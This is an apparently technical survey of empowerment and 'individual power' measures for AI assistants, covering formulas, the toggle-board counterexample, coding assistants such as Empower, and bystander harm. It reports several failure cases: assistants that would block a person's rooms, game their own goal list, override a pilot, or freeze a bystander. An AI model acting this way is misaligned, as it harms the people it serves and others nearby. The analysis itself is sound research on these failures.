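The first step is to give each goal g a capability C between 0 and 1. If the current state s is already in g, then C = 1. Otherwise

C(s, g) = γ · (average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′),

and C is 0 if the process ends before she attains the goal. The discount γ is a little below 1, so C is the probability that she attains the goal, reduced for the time it takes. If she is certain to reach the kitchen in three steps and γ is 0.99, her capability for that goal is 0.97.

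This formula satisfies six axioms. Capability must depend only on the probability of each course of events. It must be zero exactly when she has no chance of attaining the goal, and 1 only when she has already attained it, because goals can become pointless while people wait. The other three axioms require it to be a continuous, increasing and consistent function of the capabilities in the next states. Other formulas also satisfy the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

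The second step combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so goals she can attain reliably count for more. If she can attain either of two goals for certain, her individual power is 1 bit. If she can attain any of four goals but only half the time, her power would also be 1 bit with ζ = 1, but it is 0 with ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 because it is symmetric when the goals are k separate outcomes, giving log₂ k bits to someone who can choose freely among them and −log₂ k bits to someone whose outcome is pure chance.

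This formula also comes from axioms: goals out of reach add nothing, delaying all goals equally doesn't change which situation ranks higher, and the values for two unrelated areas of life add up. Another axiom, neutrality, makes the result depend only on the capabilities and not on which goals they belong to, so being able to reach a hospital counts as much as being able to reach a park bench.

If the person in the house makes no mistakes and the modeller ignores discounting, her individual power is the logarithm of the number of goals she can attain. With one goal for each of the four rooms, it is 2 bits. The dial adds nothing to her individual power, so an assistant choosing between giving her the dial and unlocking her door would unlock the door. If the kitchen door jams and a storeroom opens instead, her empowerment by room stays at 2 bits, but her individual power falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58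 bits because she can attain only three of the four goals.

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power with ζ = 1 is at least as high as empowerment in a one-step choice if every outcome is a separate goal and the person always picks the best action for her goal. For the faulty lamp panel, which lights the wrong lamp one time in four, individual power is log₂ (0.75 + 0.75) = 0.58 bits and empowerment is 0.19 bits. With ζ = 2, individual power falls to 0.17 bits.

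### What the model of her behaviour changes

Unlike empowerment, individual power depends on a model of how the person would behave for each goal she might have. That model can include habits, mistakes and false beliefs, so telling her the code to a locked door raises her individual power if, in the model, she would otherwise have to guess.

The model also affects how many options are good for her. In one common model, a person usually picks the better option but sometimes errs. If exactly one of k options attains her goal, she picks it with probability

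e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Each new option adds a goal but also makes it easier to pick wrongly. Heitzig and Potham show that individual power peaks at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. They count this as an advantage, since an assistant that maximises empowerment would offer as many options as it could. The table shows the effect for β = 3 and ζ = 2, where the peak is at about 19 options.

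| Options, each for a different goal | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power without mistakes (bits) | Individual power with mistakes (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 2 | 1.60 |
| 19 | 53% | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 | 1.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 13.29 | −4.64 |

Dividing goals more finely can therefore lower the result, whereas dividing outcomes more finely never lowers empowerment. Suppose each square of the house is one option and one goal. Locked in a room of 25 squares, the person has 2.38 bits of individual power. With the door open, she has 100 options but 1.51 bits, so an assistant maximising this measure would leave her locked in. If each room is instead one option and one goal, unlocking the door raises her individual power from 0 to 1.60 bits.

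The problem comes from modelling her choice as a single pick from a list of 100. If she first picks a room and then a square within it, with the same β each time, she reaches the right square 40% of the time. Her individual power is then 3.97 bits, and the effect of unlocking the door is positive again, at 1.60 bits. So whether opening a door helps or harms her can depend on how the modeller divides her choice into steps.

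### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the mutual information between a person's goal and the path of states that follows. It measures how much an observer would learn about the person's goal by watching that path. With N equally likely goals, it is at most log₂ N bits.

They prove a chain of inequalities:

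B ≤ I(G; path) ≤ I(A → path) ≤ E.

B is a minimum that follows from individual power. Suppose the observer always guesses that the person wanted whatever she attained. If she usually attains her goal, this guess is usually right, and a standard result called Fano's inequality converts a low error rate into a minimum amount of information:

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂ (N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^I / N.

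Here I is individual power, and e is an upper limit on the observer's error rate. If e exceeds (N − 1)/N, the error rate of random guessing, B is zero. The formula requires goals that don't overlap. If the person attains each of four goals 90% of the time, and ζ = 1, then e is 10% and B is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2.

The next quantity in the chain after goal revelation is directed information, I(A → path). It adds up, over all steps, how much her actions so far reveal about the next state, given the earlier states. Her goal can affect the world only through her actions, so the path can't reveal more about her goal than the directed information. Directed information leaves out chance events that she only observes. For the two light switches with opposite wiring, it therefore gives 1 bit even if the model records which switch she reached, whereas process empowerment gave 2.

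E is the largest directed information that any behaviour could produce, so it is at least the value for her actual behaviour. E is a closed-loop form of empowerment that counts whole paths. For the faulty lamp panel, if she is equally likely to want either lamp and presses the matching button, all four quantities are 0.19 bits.

The chain holds in only one direction. High individual power guarantees some goal revelation, and goal revelation requires some empowerment, but a person can have high empowerment and attain none of her goals. High goal revelation doesn't guarantee that she attains them either. On a better panel that lights the chosen lamp nine times in ten and otherwise lights neither, goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires, it is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can work out which lamp she wanted from the one that came on. But she now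 never gets the lamp she wanted, and B drops from 0.53 bits to zero.

This result assumes that she keeps pressing the button for the lamp she wants. If she notices the swap, she can press the other button and succeed nine times in ten again. Whether the swap disempowers her depends on the model of her behaviour, which neither empowerment nor goal revelation includes.

### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also construct a case in which empowerment favours the worse of two situations. A person stands in a hall with four rooms off it and a board of seven on/off switches. In each of three steps she can try to enter a room, try to flip a switch, or wait. She stays in the first room she enters. Her goal is to get into one particular room, and no goal depends on the switches. In one situation the switches work but the rooms are blocked, and in the other the rooms are open but the switches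 don't work. A robot chooses which situation she is in.

When the switches work, she has eight distinguishable moves at each step, because trying to enter a room has the same result as waiting. That makes 8³ = 512 paths, or 9 bits. When the rooms are open, she can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall throughout. That makes 13 paths, or 3.70 bits.

The paper counts whole paths, which tends to favour long sequences of trivial changes, but counting only final states doesn't reverse the ranking. Three steps can leave the board in any setting with at most three switches flipped. There are 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 such settings, or 6 bits. With the rooms open, she can finish in five places, or 2.32 bits.

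| Measure | Switches work | Rooms open |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, whole paths (bits) | 9 | 3.70 |
| Empowerment, final states (bits) | 6 | 2.32 |
| Goal revelation (bits) | 0 | 2 |
| Chance of attaining her goal | 0% | 100% |

A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore block every room she might want to enter. It would make the same choice with two switches instead of seven if the modeller counts paths, or with three if the modeller counts final states. Adding switches widens the gap without limit.

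Individual power ranks the two situations correctly because the list of goals leaves out the switches. If one of the switches turned on the heating, the board would no longer be worthless, and the ranking would depend on whether the modeller had listed warmth as a goal.

### Agreement in random worlds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, because an artificial example doesn't show how often the measures disagree. In every state, a person could choose among eight actions, each with its own randomly drawn probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Each outcome was a goal, and she always chose the action most likely to attain her goal.

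The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the minimum B was 0.274 bits. Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state as the best of the 50 in 57.8% of environments, while goal revelation and B agreed on the best state in 41.8%. B ranks states here exactly as individual power does.

Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would share a best state only 2% of the time, so the paper's comparison to a coin flip understates this level of agreement. Many of the disagreements were also between states that both measures rated highly. The state with the most goal revelation ranked, on average, at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment. However, these environments contained nothing like the switches, because every outcome was something the person might want. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation also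 fell as the worlds grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

### Goals have a granularity too

Counting goals ignores differences between states that no goal depends on, but the modeller still has to decide how finely to divide the goals. In the house, one goal per room gives 2 bits and one goal per square gives 6.64 bits, the same as the empowerment values for rooms and squares.

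An uneven list of goals distorts comparisons, just as an uneven division of the floor did. Suppose the modeller lists 97 meals the person could make in the kitchen as separate goals, but only one goal for each of the other three rooms. The person then has 100 goals. Losing the kitchen lowers her individual power by 5.06 bits, while losing the bedroom lowers it by 0.01. With one goal per room, either loss would lower it by 0.42 bits. Neutrality makes this distortion unavoidable because it counts every goal equally. Adding near-duplicate goals therefore raises individual power, even though adding duplicate actions never raises empowerment.

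Overlapping goals cause a different problem. Suppose the list contains the four rooms and also "be indoors", "be warm" and "be dry". A person locked on one square of a warm, dry kitchen has attained four of these seven goals, so her individual power is 2 bits, although she has no choice. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, suggests goals that divide up the possible outcomes without overlapping. Then at most one goal can hold at a time, and someone with no choice has at most 0 bits.

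Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a second minimum for goal revelation that does allow overlap. It compares P, the probability that the person's path satisfies the goal she is pursuing, with Q, the probability that the same path would satisfy a goal picked at random from the list:

P log₂ (P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂ ((1 − P)/(1 − Q)).

For the person locked in the kitchen, both probabilities are 4/7, so the result is correctly zero. The result can be positive even when P is lower than Q, so a modeller has to check that pursuing a goal makes success more likely. Companies could estimate both probabilities from usage records, as long as the records show what each user was trying to do and which goals each path satisfied. The paper recommends using the result only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the measurement.

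The 2026 version of individual power has a further condition, called coverage, which requires every state to belong to at least one goal. Coverage keeps individual power from falling below zero, because the current state always counts as one attained goal. But it also limits what the modeller can leave out of the list of goals, so the storeroom must now belong to one. If the modeller makes it a goal of its own, the person can attain four goals both before and after the kitchen door jams, and the result no longer reflects the loss of her food. The modeller can avoid this by merging the storeroom with another room, for example as "be in the living room or the storeroom", but that takes the same kind of judgement as merging states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the condition in their own analysis.

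Both papers acknowledge the dependence on the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write that a different family of goals "gives different numbers", and that a robot maximising individual power could game the choice of family. For example, a robot that drew up its own list could add a goal for each of the dial's 1,000 settings and then hand the person the dial. They announce a companion manuscript on this failure and a possible repair, but don't describe the repair. Heitzig and Potham warn that choices about granularity and goals could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and so lead to wishful thinking.

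### Making every state a goal

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham consider removing the choice of goals altogether. Every state becomes a goal, so the list follows automatically from the model of the world. Individual power then satisfies

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ p(s′)^ζ · 2^I(s′),

where the sum covers all possible next states s′, and p(s′) is the probability that she gets to s′ next if she tries. The 1 stands for the state she is already in. If different paths can lead to the same state, each possible continuation of her path counts as a separate goal, including continuations that stop early.

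This prevents anyone from tampering with the list, but it brings back the difficulties of counting states. On the open grid, five steps allow 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 continuations, or 11.93 bits without discounting, compared with 11.61 bits for complete paths and 5.93 for final cells. The toggle board again scores higher than the open rooms, so a robot using this version would block the rooms. With the switches working, there are 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 continuations, or 9.19 bits. With the rooms open, there are 16, or 4 bits, if each path ends when she enters a room.

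The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, which rejected goals consisting of single states because they "would not behave well under world model refinements". The paper's experiment nevertheless used goals that were close to single states. In a small simulated grid, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way in all five training runs, without knowing where she wanted to go. The robot's list of her possible goals contained every open cell, so it was in effect increasing the number of cells she could reach. This worked because the grid contained no switches or dials.

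Heitzig and Potham also mention weighting the goals by how likely the person is to have them, using beliefs that the assistant updates as it learns about her. Weights would solve the problem of uneven lists, at least for someone who makes no mistakes. If the goals in each room share a quarter of the total weight, losing the kitchen subtracts 0.42 bits whether the list contains one meal or 97. Unlocking her door always adds 2 bits, however finely the modeller divides the rooms.

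But the weights have to come from evidence about what she wants, and individual power and empowerment were both meant to work without such evidence. The weights also undervalue options she will rarely use. If she wants to leave by the fire exit only one time in a thousand, locking it lowers her measured power by 0.0014 bits.

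## What granularity assistants that raise human empowerment have used

Most of the assistants that researchers have trained to raise a person's empowerment use actions and outcomes that are easy to compute, without a list of goals or weights for them. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) trained assistants to clear obstacles for a simulated person and to steady a spacecraft in a video game. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to a cooking game, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) to writing code. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this kind of help harms other people in the same space.

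| Study | Person's action | Outcome | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, grid | A random sequence of moves | Positions of the person and the blocks | Fixed number of steps |
| Du and colleagues, spacecraft | A random sequence of thruster settings | Variance of the final position | Fixed number of steps |
| Myers and colleagues | One move | State of the whole game | Random number of steps |
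| Ellis and colleagues | One token (a word or part of one) | The text so far | One step |
| Yang and colleagues | One move, then random moves | The person's own square | Three steps |

### The spread of final positions

In the grid, the person was surrounded by blocks that were too heavy for her to move but that the assistant could move. The assistant didn't know which square she wanted to reach. To score a position, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of actions, counted the different final arrangements of person and blocks, and took the logarithm of that count.

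When the person started in the centre, walled in on all four sides, she reached her goal in every trial, after 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that knew the goal got her there in 1.9 steps. Another assistant tried to infer her goal from her movements. It always succeeded when it chose between two candidate goals that included the right one, but only 55% of the time when the right one was missing, and 50% when every square was a candidate. It sometimes put a block on her goal. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no reason to revise its guess.

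Counting squares suited this test because each possible goal was a single square. The grid contained nothing like the toggle board, where most outcomes are worthless to the person, so the test could not show whether the assistant would have preferred worthless outcomes.

The spacecraft's position is continuous, so counting distinct end states doesn't work. Du and colleagues replaced the count with the variance of the final positions in ten random simulations. This is much faster to compute, but it can rank situations differently from empowerment. Suppose a person can reach only the two ends of a 10-metre corridor. If both are equally likely, the variance is 25 square metres and her empowerment is 1 bit. If she can reach ten equally likely points one metre apart, the variance falls to 8.25 square metres, while her empowerment rises to 3.32 bits. Variance also counts movement caused by wind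 as control, because it doesn't subtract the spread that remains once the action is known.

Twenty people then tried to land the spacecraft with help from an assistant that learned as they played. They landed it 33% of the time when the assistant's reward included the variance, and 17% when it didn't. The variance describes how far the craft can drift under random controls, though, not what the pilot can make it do. Participants' comments suggested that the assistant made the craft steadier but left them less control over its left and right thrusters. They rated their own control at 4.7 out of 7 with the variance reward and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

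### One move and a distant future

Myers and colleagues measure how much the person's current move reveals about the state of the game a random number of steps later. This is effective empowerment because they use the moves the person actually makes. The assistant tries to increase the sum of these values over time, with later values counting for less.

In this measure, a single move can represent a whole plan. Suppose a person in a hallway is equally likely to want the kitchen, to the north, or the bedroom, to the south. Her first step reveals which room she will be in later, so it scores 1 bit, even though she could still turn round. But someone with five possible moves can never score more than log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits at one moment, however many destinations she has.

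The assistant's reward is the difference between two scores learned by contrastive training, as in EELMA, and the same kind of ceiling applies. On grids with five to ten blocks, this assistant did much better than the one from *AvE*, which did worse than an assistant acting at random. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game, it scored 91, compared with 69 for the random assistant and 5 for the *AvE* method. A program trained to imitate human players stood in for the person in the kitchen.

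These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show how much defining the action as a single move contributed. In one experiment, setting a discount to zero made the assistant much worse, but this changed how far ahead the assistant planned, not the definition of the person's action or its outcome.

### Leaving unpredictable text to the person

Later work moved from games to language models. The method of Ellis and colleagues, called Empower, trains a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and then stop. It needs only examples of finished programs:

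1. Pick a program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely it finds the text that really came next, starting with one token and adding one more each time.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write exactly that stretch when it sees the text before the cut.

In symbols, the method chooses the largest number of tokens i for which

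−log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η,

where π̂ is the language model's probability and η is the threshold in bits. The probability of the whole stretch must therefore exceed 2^−η.

The link to empowerment starts from the information that a person's next token X carries about the later text Y, given the text so far, T:

I(X; Y | T) = H(X | T) − H(X | Y, T) ≤ H(X | T).

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about what she will type next. Empower estimates it from a single example, as −log₂ of the probability of the token she typed. A predictable token gives a low estimate, so she loses little control if the assistant types that token for her.

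If Y is the whole text and nobody deletes anything, Y still contains the token X, so H(X | Y, T) is zero and her effective empowerment equals the uncertainty about her next token. This resembles counting whole paths on the grid, because the text records every keystroke. A choice among 20 equally likely variable names carries 4.32 bits, even if the program runs the same way with any of them, while a choice between two equally likely algorithms carries 1 bit.

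Empower also doesn't compare how much control the person would have after different suggestions. It assumes that she gains control by reaching the next unpredictable point sooner. This assumption is plausible for boilerplate code, but a predictable line can still close off options she would have wanted later.

### Who decides whether to delete a customer

The threshold determines which pieces of text count as real choices. For example, a programmer might write a function that removes a customer from a shop's database. The table shows each piece of what she wrote, with an invented probability for that piece given everything before it.

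| Next piece of the program | Probability | Bits | Running total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the customer table | 95% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Find the customer's row | 90% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Delete the row permanently | 40% | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Save the table | 90% | 0.15 | 1.70 |
| Show a particular confirmation message | 15% | 2.74 | 4.44 |

With η = 0.32, the training example ends once the program has found the row. The assistant learns to stop there, and the programmer decides whether to delete the customer's record or only mark the account as closed. With η = 4, the example continues through the deletion and ends before the confirmation message. The assistant learns to decide what happens to the customer's data and let the programmer word the message.

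In use, the assistant might not make the choice she would have made. If most programs in its training data mark accounts as closed, it will probably do the same, and she has to notice and change it. She keeps her potential control because she can reject the suggestion, but the method has treated the decision as routine.

Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.32 with simulated programmers, which requires a stretch to have a probability of at least about 80%. With real people they used 4, which allows anything above about 6%. They chose 4 after a pilot study in which participants tended to prefer it. They don't report how results change across a range of thresholds.

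The running total also makes the assistant stop where there is no decision to make. If every token has a probability of 99%, the assistant stops after 22 tokens with the lower threshold and after 275 with the higher one. But because the bits are added up, the score doesn't depend on how the model splits text into tokens, as long as the whole text keeps the same probability.

Empower may miss a decision that has a strong default. Suppose 90% of programmers choose one design and 10% another. The uncertainty is 0.47 bits, which is above the lower threshold. But Empower scores the choice each programmer made, so the common design scores 0.15 bits and the rare one 3.32. Unless earlier text has already used up the threshold, nine out of ten training examples teach the assistant to keep writing past the decision.

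Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, draw the line from the cost of mistakes instead. Their assistant can leave a gap in the middle of a suggestion and carry on after it. It should leave a gap when its confidence in the best token falls below

1 − (cost of filling a gap) / (cost of correcting an error).

If correcting an error takes four times as much effort as filling a gap, the assistant should leave a gap whenever its confidence is below 75%. In the database example, it could write everything except the decision about the row and the confirmation message. The effort involved varies from one piece of code to the next, so Zhu and colleagues consider a fixed threshold unworkable and train the model to learn where to leave gaps. But they measure errors by editing effort, so a wrong deletion that is quick to correct counts for little, no matter how much damage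 it would do if nobody noticed it.

A language model may also fail to identify some open decisions. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) raises this problem about its own benchmark of 40 small coding tasks. A model drafted the benchmark's list of open decisions, so the list may omit choices that matter but that the model did not identify as open.

### Simulated and real programmers

Empower was trained on 4,138 programming problems, each with one solution. The language model Gemma-3-27B wrote the solutions and then played the programmer in the main tests. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected a suggestion from a smaller assistant, then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. Neither the assistant nor the model that judged predictability saw the problem, so only the simulated programmer knew what the program had to do.

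The table shows the share of 554 competition problems solved with each assistant. The last column gives the best result from the other methods, which included untrained assistants and assistants trained to write fixed-length stretches.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
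| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The fifth difference is small enough to be chance, but the others are large. The researchers also trained assistants on stretches of random length, between 1 and 30 tokens. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, the Llama assistant trained this way solved 11.2% of the problems, fewer than the 17.0% it solved with no training. So it matters where the training examples stop, and stopping at unpredictable text works well.

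A competition problem specifies what the program must do, and the tests check only whether it does so. An assistant that made every design decision itself would score just as well if the program worked, so the score doesn't show that the assistant left the important decisions to the programmer.

In the study with real people, 18 participants solved one of two short Python problems, first alone and then with each of two assistants. One was Empower with η = 4, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen participants said they would enjoy using Empower more. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but a majority that small could easily be due to chance.

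| Average | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions than of the other assistant's, but fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21. They deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion, but Empower's suggestions were about half as long. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of what they accepted from the other assistant. The study therefore shows that people liked shorter and rarer suggestions from a trained model, but it can't separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the training. Both problems also came with detailed specifications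 that left few design decisions open.

### Errors that change what the assistant does

An assistant can choose the best action even when its estimates of empowerment are badly wrong, as long as the errors don't change which action scores highest. Suppose unlocking a door would give a person 2 bits of empowerment and clearing a path would give her 1. If both estimates are 3 bits too high, the assistant still unlocks the door. If only the estimate for the door is wrong, and it is 1.5 bits too low, the door scores 0.5 bits and the assistant clears the path instead.

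Myers and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be off by a constant, but argue that this doesn't change which behaviour is best. This is true if training is perfect and every task lasts equally long. Perfect training rules out offsets that differ between actions, because the networks learn both to pick the outcome that followed an action and to pick the action that preceded an outcome. But if reaching the goal ends the task, an extra half a bit at every step would reward the assistant for delaying the goal.

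Something similar may have happened with the spacecraft. Variance is never negative, so the assistant collected a bonus for every moment in the air. When Du and colleagues gave this bonus too much weight, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered. The assistant adds the variance to its reward for landing, so scale also matters here. Measuring position in centimetres instead of metres would multiply the variance by 10,000, which has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 10,000.

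Shifting every score by the same amount still harms Empower, because the method compares each score with a fixed threshold. In the database example, adding 0.1 bits to every running total raises the second total from 0.23 to 0.33. With η = 0.32, the assistant would then stop before finding the customer's row, even though the order of the scores is the same.

The grid experiment in *AvE* came closest to testing for harmful errors. It compared the count of end states with its substitute, the variance, on the same task. Success stayed at 99% or more, but with the variance the average number of steps rose from 5.2 to 8.8 for a person trapped in a corner, and from 4.8 to 6.7 for one trapped in the centre. Using the variance also changed which actions the assistant preferred, and sometimes led it to block the goal.

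Myers and colleagues report task rewards but do not compare their estimates with exact values for each of the assistant's possible actions. Ellis and colleagues judged predictability with each assistant's own untrained version, so the threshold of 0.32 worked with three different models. They did not test whether those models agreed about which pieces of text were decisions.

### Harm to bystanders

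Yang and colleagues trained assistants to help one person on a five-by-five grid and measured the empowerment of a bystander on the same grid. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. In the revised version of the study, the bystander was disempowered in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities.

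These rates depend on a narrow measure of control. The paper's formula uses the bystander's whole sequence of actions, but the procedure that computes it varies only the first action. Everyone then moves at random for two steps, and the procedure records only the square where the bystander ends up. On an open grid with five possible moves, this gives her an empowerment of 0.71 bits. If she chose all three moves, she could reach 25 squares, and her empowerment would be 4.64 bits.

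The difference affects which harms the measurement captures. In one set of layouts, the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, which removes all her control under either measure. If a freeze lasted only one step, the study's measure would still fall to zero, but someone who could choose her next two moves could still reach 13 squares, which is 3.70 bits. Conversely, a box that blocks her only route to a square ten steps away doesn't affect the current value.

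Comparing a trained assistant with a random one can hide harm too. A random assistant also pushes boxes into people's way, and sometimes freezes the bystander if it can. A trained assistant might therefore leave the bystander worse off than no assistant would, without counting as disempowering her.

The layouts bias the rates in the opposite direction. The program that generated them placed some boxes next to the person receiving help and the rest away from the bystander's shortest path to her goal. The bystander therefore often started with a clear route, and the space was so small that a box moved out of the other person's way could easily block it.

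How the assistant models the bystander also matters. When assistants could freeze her, one that inferred the user's goal disempowered her in 96% of layouts, and one that maximised the user's empowerment did so in 27%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second assistant had less reason to freeze her because it already modelled her as moving at random. If so, the lower figure depends partly on that assumption, and an assistant that predicted her movements more accurately might freeze her more often.
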